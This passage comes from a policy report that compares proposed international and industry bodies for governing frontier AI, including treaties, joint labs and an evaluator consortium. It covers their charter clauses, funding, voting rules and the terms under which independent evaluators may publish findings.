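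*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a public-private partnership in which the US government would decide after consulting allies and companies. Belfield thinks Washington would reject formal voting because it might be outvoted or votes might deadlock. The allies' power would come from being able to leave, since Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies are essential to the chip supply chain. The partners would first train one pilot model, then decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger one.

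Belfield argues that the partners could share costs that may reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and that a clear lead would reduce the pressure to neglect safety. More participants would also make it harder for one leader to misuse the system secretly. Belfield compares private, national and allied projects and, by judgement rather than measurement, ranks the allied one first on five of seven qualities, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility.

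### A treaty to stop, and an industry regulator

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, want governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks, until someone can make it safely. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains a full draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that some models had already exceeded by 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and owners would have to keep any cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility.

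Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council that acts by consensus, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body under a director-general would track chips, coordinate inspections and update the limits, but either country could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent risk of human extinction is unacceptable, and that a halt works only if it covers every country. They think the United States and China could bring in nearly all other countries, but acknowledge that the political will doesn't yet exist.

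The design nearest to adoption is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. It needs no treaty or new law, and people who understand the models would write its tests. The founders will presumably want votes, but they haven't announced any voting rules.

### Four tests

A charter matters most when a member stops cooperating or the founders' assumptions turn out to be wrong. The table lists four such events and the clause in each design that would deal with each one.

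| Design | A leading developer leaves | Capabilities change greatly between reviews | One funder supplies most of the budget | A founder tries to block a finding about its own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of research groups | None | None | None | None |
| CERN for AI | None | Preset triggers for new oversight | None | General transparency duties only |
| Intelsat-style project | Limit on training outside the project | Power to change that limit | Consent of two thirds of founders, missing from the draft treaty | None |
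| Allied partnership | Priority access to chips | New funding decision for each generation | None | None |
| US–China treaty | Bans in all member states | Emergency changes for 30 days | None | Publication by the technical body, perhaps subject to veto |
| Industry regulator | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |

**When a leading developer leaves.** A developer can't resign from an organisation of governments, but it may be able to keep operating outside it. A CERN for AI would have no power over a developer that did this. The allied partnership could eventually buy all the newest chips and leave an outsider with older ones, but this would take years to work because large companies already own vast numbers of chips.

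The industry regulator is the design most exposed to resignations. A developer could leave the day before a test it expected to fail. FINRA avoids this because the law requires brokerages to belong to it, but membership of the planned regulator would be voluntary.

A government might also leave and take its developers with it. The Intelsat-style draft has no withdrawal clause and relies on hardware instead. The leaders of all the founders would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. If technically possible, each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the finished model, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock the model. These measures might stop the United States from seizing the model, but American engineers would still know how to train another. A single founder might also be able to shut down the data centres out of spite or by mistake.

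Under the US–China treaty, a departing state must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. If it then tries to build superintelligence, other members may respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Their clause would deter small countries best, because it's hard to believe that anyone would bomb data centres in the United States or China, the two members whose departure would do the most damage.

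The draft US–China treaty schedules a review conference every three years, which is a long time in AI. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The draft therefore lets the director-general change the computing limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it, so either country could end a restriction that hurt its own companies more than the other's by withholding approval.

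The Centre for Future Generations instead wants members to agree in advance on what would trigger stricter oversight. If a model reached a listed level of ability in biology, for example, the stricter oversight would apply without a new negotiation. This would avoid a rushed argument in a crisis, but only if the founders had listed the right abilities. The allied partnership has a simpler protection, because it can't train its next model until the partners agree to pay for it.

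The Intelsat-style project could change its computing limit at any time. Forethought does not list changing the limit among the major decisions, so the United States might be able to raise it with its own majority. The permanent arrangements could be left until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's founders could accept a long interim period because satellites improved slowly, but five years after AGI might be far too late to renegotiate.

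Two designs make heavy dependence on one funder unavoidable. In the Intelsat-style project, founders invest in proportion to their shares, so the United States would be by far the largest investor. In the US–China coalition, only members of the Executive Council pay, so while the council has only two members, at least one must pay half or more. If one country stopped paying, the technical body might not survive, but some checking would continue because each country would keep its own inspectors and intelligence services.

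A CERN for AI would get its money from the EU, national governments and companies, with no limit on how much any one of them could contribute. Companies could also pay for particular programmes in return for some of the intellectual property. WHO's experience with earmarked money suggests that such programmes could grow while less profitable safety research stayed short of funds.

Independent evaluation already has a funding problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. METR relies on donations and refuses payment for its evaluations, although it accepts free use of the companies'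 models. It therefore doesn't depend on the companies for income, but they could still end its access.

The draft US–China treaty might let either founder hide a finding. A surprise inspection needs the consent of both countries, so either could refuse one at its own sites. The other would still have its intelligence services and everything the technical body had collected. The body can also share information with the public if its director-general thinks this may be necessary to prevent extinction, but another article lets either country veto the body's decisions. Drafters would need to say whether that veto covers publication.

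More than a third of the founders of an Intelsat-style project could block the release of a dangerous model, provided that the treaty kept the founders' rule, but they couldn't force the project to publish its findings. In a CERN for AI, all the members would own the model and might all prefer to keep the findings private. The Centre for Future Generations proposes public safety assessments and protection for whistleblowers, but its proposal doesn't give the expert boards an explicit right to publish over the members' objections.

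### Publishing without a member's veto

Developers and evaluators have negotiated terms that a consortium could copy. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI took a similar position days later. But on 5 October the two companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

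On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

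Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level must get approval before they publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, starts at that level. Anthropic reasonably wants time to establish a working relationship with a new evaluator, but an evaluator hoping to move up a level has a reason to be gentle in its first report.

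OpenAI's November announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, covered Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A short delay can give a company time to fix a security flaw before criminals learn of it. Without a time limit on delays, repeated requests could keep a finding secret until it no longer mattered.

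METR's November report on Anthropic shows that a critical finding can be published. METR had also reviewed the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic published in August, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help others speed up. He described the review as separate from the new programme of embedded evaluators, so the review is evidence about redaction more than about the October terms.

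METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has a useful way of handling secret material. It opens with a statement that, except where noted, redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers therefore learn whether the material they can't see would change the result.

All these arrangements depend on the companies' consent, because each company chooses its evaluators. A consortium could appoint the evaluators itself and make access a condition of membership. Developers might then share less, or not join, because they couldn't exclude an evaluator they suspected of being careless with secrets. The consortium could instead let each developer reject one or two names from a list.

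### Speed against inclusion

A small group can usually agree on a charter faster than a large one. Forethought cites Intelsat's founding as an example. It acknowledges that its own list of nine rich countries is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but expects a broader project to be less feasible. The main practical objection to a small group is that excluded countries may steal the technology or race to build their own. Forethought would therefore offer them a share of the profits and access to the project's models if they stopped training large models themselves. The excluded countries would still have little say over a technology that could transform their economies and security.

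Another proposal would leave development to companies and encourage investors around the world to buy their shares. It could start without a huge public budget or a new treaty. But it would give the most influence to people and governments with money to invest, and shareholders may care more about profit than safety.

The number of members affects how quickly a body starts, but its decision rule may matter more afterwards. The US–China council has only two members, and either can stop it. A body of thirty that acts by a two-thirds vote could move faster. Founders who want to start quickly could begin with a few members and set fixed conditions for admitting others, as long as new members didn't gain a veto over every decision.

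### Developers' votes against independence

Developers have a good case for votes. They know which tests are practical, they own the models, and they're more likely to follow standards they helped to write. Because the consortium is voluntary, they may also stay out if they have no say.

If companies ran the consortium, they would be judging their own products. For this reason, the Centre for Future Generations wants elected governments in charge, with companies as advisers. It admits that governments can also distort decisions, for example by steering money to their own industries, but it would rather have politicians openly on the board than influencing a neutral-looking board in private. It would confine politicians to broad strategy, which is difficult when a single model release may be the most important strategic decision of the year.

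Taking away companies' votes doesn't remove their influence. In the Intelsat-style project, companies without votes would still do the work and own shares whose value depended on selling the result. A consortium could instead let developers vote on how to run a test and have people with no financial stake in any developer decide whether a model had passed. This would work better if those people had their own technical staff, because otherwise the developers' experts would settle most questions before the vote.

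### Would a CERN for AI distract from a treaty?

A research laboratory and an enforcement agency need different rules. Researchers benefit from openness and choose their partners, while inspectors need access that nobody can refuse and penalties for those who cheat.

Some supporters of a treaty go further and think a CERN for AI would do harm. Governments have few experts and limited patience for negotiation, and a popular laboratory could use up both. Leaders could point to it as proof that they were acting while companies carried on as before. The laboratory might even speed up the race, because the Centre for Future Generations wants it to be able to advance the world's most powerful systems one day. Scher and colleagues also argue that alignment research (work on making AI pursue the aims its developers intend) is too immature to produce a solution before superintelligence arrives.

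Supporters of joint projects reply that a laboratory could start within a year or two, while a US–China treaty may never exist. They add that researchers will need somewhere to work during a halt, since Scher and colleagues themselves want the world to use the time to solve alignment. Belfield also argues that a joint project could make a later treaty easier. If most large training runs took place in one project, inspectors would have fewer places to check, and the partners could show rival governments the records they already shared among themselves.

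The laboratory's supporters are right that research and a treaty can go together, but this depends on what the laboratory does. A laboratory with €25 billion of data centres would want to train models well above the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, and would become another interest group opposed to the treaty. A laboratory that studied existing models and developed ways to verify how people use chips would help inspectors. The objection that a laboratory would draw political attention away from a treaty is harder to settle, because nobody knows whether the officials who might create a laboratory would otherwise negotiate a treaty.

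### Sample clauses

These clauses are for a consortium of developers and independent research institutes. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

| Sample clause | Record elsewhere |
|---|---|
| **Votes.** No member and its affiliates may cast more than 25 percent of the votes. | Tested with a higher limit. From 1973, Intelsat allowed no governor more than 40 percent. |
| **Technical limits.** A technical committee may change a test or limit by a two-thirds vote. The change takes effect after 60 days unless more than a third of all members object. | Tested at a slower pace. Similar changes at the International Maritime Organization generally take 18 to 24 months. |
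| **Emergencies.** The director may tighten a limit at once for 30 days. It then lapses unless a simple majority confirms it. | Untested in this form. WHO's head can issue temporary health recommendations, but these are not binding. |
| **Early review.** If an evaluator reports that a model has a listed dangerous ability, members must meet within 30 days to review the rules that it affects. | Untested. |
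| **Withdrawal.** A member may leave on 12 months' notice. Until then it must pay its dues and admit evaluators, who may publish any work they have begun. | Notice periods tested, with mixed results. The United States gave WHO a year's notice but left owing dues. The evaluators' rights are untested. |
| **Findings.** Evaluators decide what to publish. A developer has 14 days to redact items on a fixed list, and the evaluators state whether this affects their conclusions. | Partly tested, for less than a year. METR has published critical findings with redactions. The deadline is untested. |
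| **Conflicts of interest.** A member may not vote on a finding, penalty or exemption that concerns its own model. | Tested, with poor results. The UN Charter has a similar rule for some Security Council votes, but members have rarely applied it. |
| **Money.** No member may pay more than 25 percent of the budget or earmark its dues. The consortium keeps a year's costs in reserve. | Limit tested among governments at CERN. Untested in a body with so few funders. |
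| **Vacancies.** Officials whose terms end stay until members choose successors. | Tested. Judges of the International Court of Justice do this. |
| **Other forums.** Members may pursue the same aims elsewhere, and a group of them may use the consortium's staff and records if it pays for them. | Untested as a charter clause. The United States objected when other WTO members wanted to use its resources for a substitute appeal court. |
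| **Protected clauses.** Changing the purpose, the right to leave or this clause requires seven eighths of the members. | Tested with a stricter rule. The IMF requires every member's consent to change a few basic rights. |

Some of these clauses affect who can join or make decisions. For example, if each member's dues were capped at 25 percent of the budget, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could together pay at most 75 percent and would need at least one more funder.

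The conflict-of-interest clause also needs a rule for counting votes. Suppose a consortium of eight members needs six votes to pass a decision. If the developer under review can't vote, six of the other seven must agree, so two allies can block a decision against it. If the charter instead requires two thirds of those entitled to vote, five votes are enough, and the developer needs three allies to block the decision.
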